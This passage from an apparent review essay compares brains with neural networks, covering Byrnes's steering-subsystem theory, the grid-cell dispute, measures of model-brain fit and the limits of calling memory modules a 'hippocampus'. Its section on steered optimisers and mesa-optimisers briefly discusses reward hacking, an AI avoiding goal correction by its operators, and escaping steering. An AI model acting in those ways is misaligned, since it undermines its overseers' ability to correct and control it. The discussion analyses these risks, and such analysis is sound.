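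Stimulation experiments provide more direct evidence of function. Chen and Macosko cite studies in which activating specific groups of cells in rodents produced thirst, itch, nausea or the effects of social isolation, and cases in which stimulating the midbrain or hypothalamus of human patients caused despair or shame. These results connect specific cells to specific drives. To show that the cells also drive learning, an experimenter could activate them whenever an animal meets a neutral cue. The experimenter would then test whether the cue alone alters the animal's behaviour, and whether that effect depends on new changes in the striatum or cortex.

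The preprint is not independent support for Byrnes's theory. Chen and Macosko credit him with inspiring the subsystem concept and thank him for help during the writing. They also thank Marblestone, who cites one of the 2023 atlases, which Chen helped produce, as evidence for the theory. The measurements come from several research groups and do not depend on the theory, but the people interpreting them this way have influenced one another.

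### Steered optimisers and mesa-optimisers

Byrnes's steered optimisers have an inner part that learns, plans and acts while another part keeps sending it training signals. In the brain, the inner part is the learning subsystem. A mesa-optimiser, by contrast, is itself a product of training and may then run without further signals.

| | Steered optimiser | Mesa-optimiser |
|---|---|---|
| Origin of the inner algorithm | Engineers write it | Training finds it |
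| Learning time | As little as one long run | Probably millions of training episodes |
| Training signals during use | Continue | May be absent |
| Origin of the inner goal | The learner forms goals from the signals it receives | Training leaves the goal in the network, if there is one |

The two categories can overlap. Byrnes points out that humans fit both, because evolution searched for the brain's algorithms and the steering subsystem trains each brain throughout life.

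A steered optimiser needs such signals because its engineers cannot write the goal directly into the program. A program meant to make paperclips, for example, has no concept of a paperclip until it learns one. A reward can then attach a goal to that concept, just as an unexpectedly delicious food gives a person the goal of eating it again. The person may go to a different shop to find it, following a plan that no innate circuit contains.

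Both designs face the problem of choosing the right training signal, which researchers call outer alignment. Chen and Macosko give the example of an AI system that was trained on a boat-racing game and learned to circle endlessly, collecting power-ups, because this earned more points than finishing the race.

Inner alignment concerns whether the goal a system acquires matches the training signal. A mesa-optimiser's goal may match the signal only in training situations, as with the red doors in Hubinger and colleagues' mazes. When the situation changes, there may no longer be a signal to correct the goal.

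A steered optimiser can still receive corrections, but it can also learn to anticipate them. Byrnes's example is a person who refuses a drug for fear of addiction. After the first dose, the reward system would create a strong desire for the drug, so the person avoids that dose to protect their current goals. This choice is sensible for the person but a failure from the point of view of an imagined designer who built the reward system to make people want the drug. An AI system could similarly avoid situations in which its operators would change its goals.

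A learner might instead come to value the reward signal itself, and look for ways to produce it without doing what the signal was meant to encourage. Byrnes compares this to hedonism. He thinks steering a system towards the programmers' intentions would be more promising, but acknowledges that nobody has a clear standard for doing so.

### Objections and replies

Critics can object that a region's anatomy does not establish what it does. Dividing the brain into an upper part that learns and a lower part that supplies urges also resembles the discredited triune brain theory, in which a "reptilian" brain, a limbic system and a neocortex evolved one on top of another. Byrnes accepts the resemblance but rejects the theory's evolutionary story. He argues that the earliest vertebrates already had simple versions of both parts, and that fruit flies have a counterpart to each. He divides the brain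 by whether each region learns from scratch, so one small exception would move the boundary without refuting the idea.

This reply makes the division a testable claim about function, but the tests are difficult. If the cortex is useless at birth, other regions must produce everything useful that a newborn does. Byrnes cites a 2023 article by Blumberg and Adolph concluding that cortical control of the eyes, face, head and limbs is absent at birth and emerges slowly. However, researchers have argued for decades about whether newborns imitate an adult who sticks out their tongue or merely respond that way to anything interesting. A three-month-old has also had about four million waking seconds to learn, and some learning may happen in the womb.

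Byrnes also argues from the similarity of cortical regions. If areas for vision, language and planning all run roughly the same algorithm, the differences between them probably come from what each has learned. Neuroscientists disagree about whether the cortex is that uniform. Even if it is, evolution could still have given some connections useful starting strengths.

A second difficulty is that learned and innate processes are entangled, because the hypothalamus changes with experience. Mice that keep winning fights become more aggressive, and rats that repeatedly run dangerously short of salt develop a larger appetite for it. Byrnes replies that these changes are more like a counter in a computer program than like training a network. A circuit that tallies victories may need only one adjustable number, and enlarging the circuit would not make it count better. He accepts a grey area in principle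 but says that every real example he has examined falls clearly on one side.

Such judgements can be uncertain, as with the superior colliculus, which keeps its maps of sight, sound and eye movement aligned and can correct them when an animal wears prism glasses. Byrnes guesses that this might take as few as eight adjustable numbers, but says he does not know the details. If it took thousands, it would look much more like learning from scratch.

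Rewards also depend on both subsystems. A reader asked Byrnes whether curiosity might come from the organisation of the telencephalon instead of the brainstem. Byrnes conceded that signals from the telencephalon contribute to the calculation of reward, and said that assigning a connection between the two to one side is "a little bit arbitrary". Researchers can still ask which parts of the calculation are innate, but they may not be able to answer by identifying a brain region.

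The objection that matters most for AI is that a small steering subsystem may fail to supervise a much larger learner. The human steering subsystem makes up less than 10 per cent of the brain and cannot represent most of what the rest has learned. The imbalance varies between species, with the telencephalon, which is mostly cortex and striatum, taking up 87 per cent of brain volume in humans, 51 per cent in chickens and 22 per cent in frogs. Yet people eat when they are hungry and seek company when they are lonely, so a supervisor need not match the learner in size to influence it.

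However, subcortical circuits can influence the cortex without reliably controlling it. Chen and Macosko describe how processed sugar, addictive substances and social media exploit drives that evolved in very different conditions. People can also work out how their own rewards operate and arrange their lives around them, for example by using a trick to make a dull task feel more satisfying.

Byrnes suggests that the supervisor in an artificial system need not be simple. It could be an AI slightly less powerful than the learner, running in several fast copies and using tools to inspect the learner's internal activity. The learner might also become motivated to accept correction. Byrnes presents these as possibilities, not solutions. A reader suggested that a misaligned system might try to escape its steering early and clumsily, while people could still stop it. Byrnes answered that the system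 might not understand the steering signals until it could already plan around them.

### What a memory network has instead

Adding an external memory to a network does not give it anything like a steering subsystem. A memory that starts empty belongs in Byrnes's learning subsystem, along with the hippocampus. It may change what the network can remember, and therefore how well it pursues a goal, but it does not score the results.

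The closest counterpart to the brain's steering subsystem is whatever computes the loss or reward during training. This process is usually outside the network and stops when training ends. The steering subsystem operates for life and receives its own sensory input.

A network with frozen slow weights may still receive rewards as input, as Ritter and colleagues' agent did. If the experimenters had begun to reward a completely different kind of behaviour, the agent could have adapted only as far as its existing learning procedure allowed. In a steered optimiser, those rewards could also change the learning procedure.

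Titans is a partial exception because its memory keeps reducing a recall error during use, but that error does not measure whether the model's answers are true or useful. EVAF's valence score is somewhat closer to steering, but it affects only what the system stores and does not reward or punish its actions.

Developers of language models often add a reward late in training, through reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare the model's answers, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and developers use its scores to adjust the language model's weights. In Byrnes's terms, the reward model resembles a Thought Assessor because it learns to predict someone else's reaction. Human judgements take the place of the innate signal.

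Chen and Macosko argue that this method adds goals only after the network has acquired most of its abilities, and that AI systems may lack the rich set of opposing drives that evolution gave to animals. The atlases cannot show that a more elaborate reward would make an AI system safer, because safety may depend more on which drives the reward includes than on how many. Byrnes notes that highly capable sociopaths understand ethics perfectly well but have little motivation to follow it. He warns that engineers could build a working steering subsystem from curiosity and a desire for money, leaving out the social instincts that make people care about one another.

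Byrnes does not apply his theory directly to language models. When a reader asked whether the usual helpfulness of these models counts against his concerns, he said it was irrelevant because the models differ too much from the brain-like systems he has in mind. Another reader suggested that a system resembling the cortex might be safer if text prompts directed it instead of a brain-like steering subsystem.

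An agent that keeps notes shows what prompts and memory can and cannot replace. Suppose it books a flight with a very short connection, the traveller complains, and the agent writes "allow two hours between flights". The note can improve its next booking, but the complaint has not changed the weights that determine how the agent interprets complaints or decides what to write down. If the agent had misunderstood the traveller, it would have saved the misunderstanding in the same way.

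## General objections to comparing neural networks with brains

Critics of Byrnes's theory question one way of dividing the brain, but other objections apply to almost any comparison between a network and a brain. The most basic is that a network can match brain data without working like a brain. Researchers have debated this in most detail for grid cells, the entorhinal neurons that fire when an animal is at regularly spaced locations.

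### Grid cells in networks trained to navigate

An animal can keep track of its position in the dark by adding up its own movements. This is called path integration, and grid cells appear to support it. *If Grid Cells Are the Answer, What Is the Question?* (Dorrell and Whittington, 2026) cites an experiment in which removing one type of receptor disrupted grid cells, spared other spatial cells and impaired path integration.

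Several groups reported that artificial networks, like brains, develop grid cells when they learn to path-integrate. Sorscher, Mel and colleagues added in *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells* that such networks fit neural recordings significantly better than hand-designed models. If path integration alone produced grid cells in a network, the brain might well have them for the same reason.

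Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete, in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*, tested how often networks trained to track position develop grid cells. They trained more than 11,000 networks on simulated walks around a room 2.2 metres square. Each network received its starting position and its velocity at every step, and had to output its position. They varied the architecture, the training algorithm and the form of the output, concentrating on settings close to those that had produced grid cells before. They counted a network as having possible grid cells if even one of its units scored above 0.8 on a standard measure of hexagonal regularity.

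Most of the networks learned to locate themselves to within 10 centimetres, but few had even one grid-like unit. No grid cells appeared when the networks reported coordinates, or when they reproduced the activity of simulated place cells that each responded in a simple bump around one location. Grid cells appeared only when each simulated place cell also had a ring of suppressed activity around its bump, a feature that real place cells lack.

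The ring matters because it builds a spacing into the answer. Any pattern of activity across a room is a sum of waves with different spatial frequencies, k. Suppose the bump is a bell curve of width 1, and the ring comes from subtracting a bell curve twice as wide with the same total. The strength of each wave is then exp(−k²/2) for the bump alone and exp(−k²/2) − exp(−2k²) for the bump with its ring.

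| Frequency k | Bump alone | Bump with ring |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.28 |
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 0.14 |

The bump alone is strongest at frequency zero, which means no repeating pattern. With the ring, the strongest wave has a frequency of about 0.96 and repeats every 6.5 widths. Training a network to reproduce these targets favors representing that wave, whether or not the network navigates. Doubling the bump's width would double the spacing, and Schaeffer and colleagues found that grid spacing in their networks did increase with the width the programmer chose.

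The networks also almost always learned grid cells with a single spacing, whereas an animal has several groups of grid cells, called modules, and the spacing grows by a factor of about 1.4 from one module to the next. When the researchers gave the simulated place cells several bumps of varied sizes, as real place cells often have, the networks navigated just as well but the grid cells disappeared.

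#### The published responses

Sorscher, Mel and colleagues (2022) replied in *When and why grid cells appear or not in trained path integrators* that these results agreed with their earlier theory, because grid cells appeared exactly when the theory predicted they would.

Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators*, answered that the theory describes the targets, not path integration. They pointed out that simple networks without velocity information can develop grid cells when trained on the same targets. They also disputed the theory's accuracy, citing 1,086 runs in the original study that used a closely related target with settings for which the theory predicted grids. Only one run did as well as the standard grid-producing target, and two more runs with the same settings but different random starts did poorly.

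The two groups were partly answering different questions. Sorscher's group asked which conditions produce grid cells, and Schaeffer's asked whether learning to path-integrate is enough to produce them. On the second question, the evidence favours Schaeffer's group. Dorrell and Whittington nevertheless find that path integration has a role, because it aligns the grids. Without it, targets with a ring produce grids whose orientations fall into two groups 30 degrees apart, whereas the grid cells in one module of a real brain share an orientation. Two models, including Dorrell and Whittington's own, also produce several modules by combining path integration with a different measure of how well the code distinguishes locations.

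A network with units that closely resemble grid cells may not use them. In the leading theory of the biological circuit, cells that respond to both grid position and direction of movement shift the circuit's activity as the animal moves, and measured connections between neurons fit this theory. In standard trained recurrent networks, units that fire in parallel bands do the path integration, and the networks can navigate without their grid units. This weakens the case for inferring a shared mechanism from the grid-like and band-like units in the modified transformer that Whittington and colleagues compared with the hippocampal system.

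### How a network can fit recordings for the wrong reason

One of the disputed networks predicted recordings from the mouse entorhinal cortex almost as well as recordings from other mice did. Schaeffer and colleagues wondered how it could predict them so well with so few realistic grid cells.

They suggest that a network may match brain recordings better simply because its units are more varied. Researchers often test a network by trying to reproduce each recorded neuron's activity as a weighted sum of the activities of the network's units, and more varied units give this method more patterns to combine. Suppose a neuron fires at both ends of a corridor, while one unit fires only at the left end and another only at the right. The sum of the two units matches the neuron perfectly, although neither unit behaves like it.

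A common measure of this variety is the participation ratio,

(Σλ)² / Σλ²,

where each λ is the amount of variation in one independent direction. If activity varies equally in four directions, the ratio is 4, and if one direction contains all the variation, it is 1. Schaeffer and colleagues trained five architectures five times each and found that those with higher ratios had better published scores for predicting mouse neurons. They warned that this correlation was not yet strong evidence, but two other groups found the same relationship in macaque vision and human hearing. Testing on data held back from the fit guards against overfitting, but it does not remove the advantage of having more patterns to combine.

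Doerig, Sommers and colleagues (2022), in *The neuroconnectionist research programme*, defend the use of networks as brain models but accept that measures of the similarity between the two have limits. When network units are used to predict neural activity, a single unit could in principle account for thousands of neurons. Another common method compares which stimuli a brain and a network treat as similar, but it sometimes cannot tell different architectures apart. A good fit is also not enough, because some models of vision predict activity in the visual cortex well yet can misclassify an image after tiny changes that would not fool a person. For several years, networks that were better at recognising objects were also better at predicting neural activity, but that trend has ended.

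The best reply from defenders of the comparison is that researchers can use a network to predict results before collecting the data. Several groups have used networks to design images for particular neurons in animals, and these images made the neurons fire more than natural images did. A network that had only fitted old recordings could easily have failed this test. Success leaves open whether the neuron and the network reach the same response by the same steps, but it rules out more rival models than a fit to existing data does.

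### Which missing biology matters for memory

Artificial networks leave out most of what neuroscientists know about neurons. In 1998 O'Reilly, one of the originators of CLS theory, listed six minimum principles for a biologically inspired network. *Should attention be all we need?* (2022) reports that the networks of the time met only two of them, distributed codes and learning from errors, and that little had changed since. Fishman and Hancox-Li, who wrote the paper, argue that engineers keep whatever works. Adding a simple version of the processing in dendrites, the branches that receive a neuron's inputs, might mean changing one line of code, but few engineers have done it.

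Doerig and colleagues reply that the simplification is deliberate. A model that copied every molecule would be as hard to understand as a brain, so they prefer to start simple and add a biological detail when a model fails without it. For example, early vision networks passed signals in only one direction and could not reproduce how neural responses change over time. Adding recurrent connections, which the brain also has, improved the match.

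Doerig and colleagues base this defence on the philosopher Imre Lakatos, who distinguished a research programme's core assumptions from the surrounding hypotheses that experiments test. When planets strayed from their predicted paths, for example, astronomers looked for an unseen planet before questioning Newton's laws. Doerig and colleagues likewise treat the failures of particular networks as "signposts, not roadblocks". This risks creating a programme that no failure could count against, but they answer that a programme should be judged by whether it keeps producing new predictions that experiments confirm. Their argument defends the general practice of modelling brains with networks, but not any particular analogy. The claim that a certain memory module works like the hippocampus is one of the surrounding hypotheses, so experiments could refute it even if the programme succeeds.

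For memory, the importance of an omission depends on the claim.

**Local learning rules.** A synapse can probably use only nearby signals, such as the activity of the two neurons it joins. The simplest fast weights also need only local signals, because writing a value v under a key k changes the connection from unit j to unit i by vᵢkⱼ. The multi-layer memory in Titans needs more than local signals, because the right change to a connection in an early layer depends on the weights in later layers. This makes the simpler design the better candidate for a fast-storage mechanism that brains and networks share, even if Titans stores more. Both designs learn their slow weights through training that sends error information backwards through the whole network, so neither realistically explains how the neocortex learns.

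**Neuromodulators.** Dopamine and similar chemicals influence which experiences the brain retains. Titans adjusts the size of each update to its input, and EVAF favours emotional text, so both reproduce part of this function. But neither has a body whose needs change, as an animal does when the smell of food matters to it before a meal and not after. This omission is a serious problem for comparisons of what brains and networks remember, but much less serious for comparisons of how they find a stored item.

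Neurons communicate in brief pulses called spikes, and their timing matters for replay. A replay buffer copies whole records and does not need this timing. Experiments with a replay buffer can therefore test whether rehearsing old examples prevents interference, but not how a sleeping brain rehearses them.

**Dendrites.** Leaving out dendrites changes how many units a memory needs to tell similar inputs apart, but not whether it can do so. For example, a standard artificial unit, which adds weighted inputs and applies a threshold, cannot respond to A with B and to C with D but not to A with C or B with D. The first two pairs must each exceed the threshold and the other two must not, yet the first two add up to the same total as the other two. A neuron could do it with two dendritic branches that each respond only when both of their inputs are active, and so could a small network of standard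 units.

### What comes with the name "hippocampus"

Suppose a company gives its customer-service assistant a searchable archive of past conversations and calls it the assistant's hippocampus. The archive gives a furious complaint the same weight as a question about opening hours, and the company has not trained the language model on either. But a manager who knows a little neuroscience might expect serious complaints to stand out in memory, and might expect the assistant to absorb the lessons of old conversations over time. If the manager deletes the oldest records after a year to save money, the assistant loses everything in them.

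The name can also lead people to expect faults that the archive lacks. Human recall reconstructs events and can distort them, whereas the archive returns an exact copy of what was stored. If the assistant misreports a conversation, an engineer might therefore blame the storage, even though the error probably arose when the program chose a record or when the language model read it.

Such names do have a use, because an analogy can suggest a good design even if it is false as a description. Hippocampal indexing theory led to the design of HippoRAG, and studies of the visual cortex inspired the convolutional networks that once dominated computer vision. *The Curious Case of Developmental BERTology* (Wang, 2020) proposes separate standards for engineering and science. An analogy is useful in engineering if it suggests features that engineers can benchmark, but it is helpful in science only if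 it makes predictions that experiments could refute. HippoRAG's retrieval scores meet the engineering standard but are irrelevant to the scientific one.

Salehjahromi and colleagues propose borrowing experimental questions instead of comparing anatomy. Researchers who edit facts in language models already check whether an edit survives rewording, leaves unrelated facts alone and lasts. Salehjahromi and colleagues suggest similar tests for an animal that has learned that a once-dangerous place is safe, checking whether it also relaxes in similar places, whether it keeps its other fears and whether the old fear returns under stress. These tests don't require any part of the language model to resemble the amygdala or hippocampus.

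They also compare what experimenters can do in each system. In a language model, researchers can make a lasting, targeted change to one association. They can do this only partly in rodents, and not yet with any precision in humans or macaques. Nobody can delete one association from any of these systems without affecting related knowledge. Editing an external store has no biological counterpart, because no experimenter can change one memory in a brain while leaving the rest of the system untouched.

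The proposal has not yet been shown to work. Its main example is a hypothetical finding that an outdated fact stays active inside a model even when the model gives the new answer, which might then inspire a brain experiment. Salehjahromi and colleagues insist that results from language models can suggest hypotheses about the brain but are not evidence about it.

### Comparing learning problems

If architectures differ so much, it may be better to compare the problems that brains and networks have to solve. Rothschild (2026) makes this case for learning in general in *The New Associationism*. He argues that systems as different as language models and game-playing programs mostly learn the same way, by comparing their outputs with a target and making small corrections. They differ mainly in how they obtain the target. For a photograph, the target may be a label supplied by a person, while for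 a language model it is the next word of the text.

The reinforcement learning researcher Richard Sutton has said that supervised learning "is not something that happens in nature". Rothschild accepts this for learning from ready-made labels, but suggests that brains may have found other ways to generate targets. Byrnes's Thought Assessors, which learn from innate signals, would be an example. Rothschild sets out what would follow if current AI systems turned out to be good models of human learning, but does not claim to have shown that people learn this way.

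The argument about interference in complementary learning systems (CLS) theory does not depend on spikes or dendrites, so their absence from a network does not weaken it.

This approach is weak because one problem can have many solutions. Shuffling a saved dataset also prevents interference, and thousands of networks solved path integration without grid cells. Schaeffer and colleagues add that different objectives can also lead to the same solution, so a shared solution does not imply a shared objective. They expect brains and networks to share what a task requires of any learner, such as some representation of position, but not the behaviour of single cells. Rothschild warns that the comparison can be too easy to make, because almost any learning can be redescribed as correction towards a target. He considers it informative only if the target is precise enough to drive learning in practice.

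A learning problem shared by brains and neural networks can justify giving a network a fast store and a slow learner, but engineers can't use it to predict what will happen when one of them fails, because that depends on the mechanism.

### Four checks for a brain analogy

These objections suggest four checks that anyone can apply before accepting an analogy. Suppose the company with the conversation archive improves its assistant by training the language model every night on a random sample of all the saved conversations, old and new. It then announces that the assistant "consolidates memories during sleep, just as the hippocampus does".

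| Check | What the company would have to provide |
|---|---|
| A stated mapping | The archive corresponds to the hippocampus, the slow weights to the neocortex and the nightly training to replay. "Just as" claims a shared mechanism, not only a shared function |
| A prediction that a rival lacks | If someone deletes the archive, the assistant will keep more facts from old conversations than from recent ones. With an archive but no nightly training, it would lose both |
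| An intervention on both sides | Stop the nightly training in the assistant, disrupt replay in animals, and compare the effects on recent and older memories |
| A declared point of failure | Withdraw "consolidates" if old facts survive no better than new ones, and "just as" if the two interventions have different effects |

Suppose the assistant heard 100 arbitrary facts in each of ten weeks and, after the company deletes the archive, still knows 60 from the first week and 5 from the last. The company predicted this result. It also counts against a second rival explanation, that the program trained the model only on each day's new conversations, because later training would then probably have overwritten the oldest facts first.

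The analogy is weaker for interventions. If the company restores the archive and stops the nightly training for a week, the assistant can still look up everything it heard that week. In rodents, however, disrupting the link between ripples and spindles impaired recent memories too. The company could reasonably object that the disruption may also have affected storage within the hippocampus, which would make it a poor match for switching off the training program. But then replay in the brain may do something that the nightly training does not. Until an experiment separates the two effects, the company can say that its assistant gradually learns from saved conversations, but not that it learns just as the hippocampus does.
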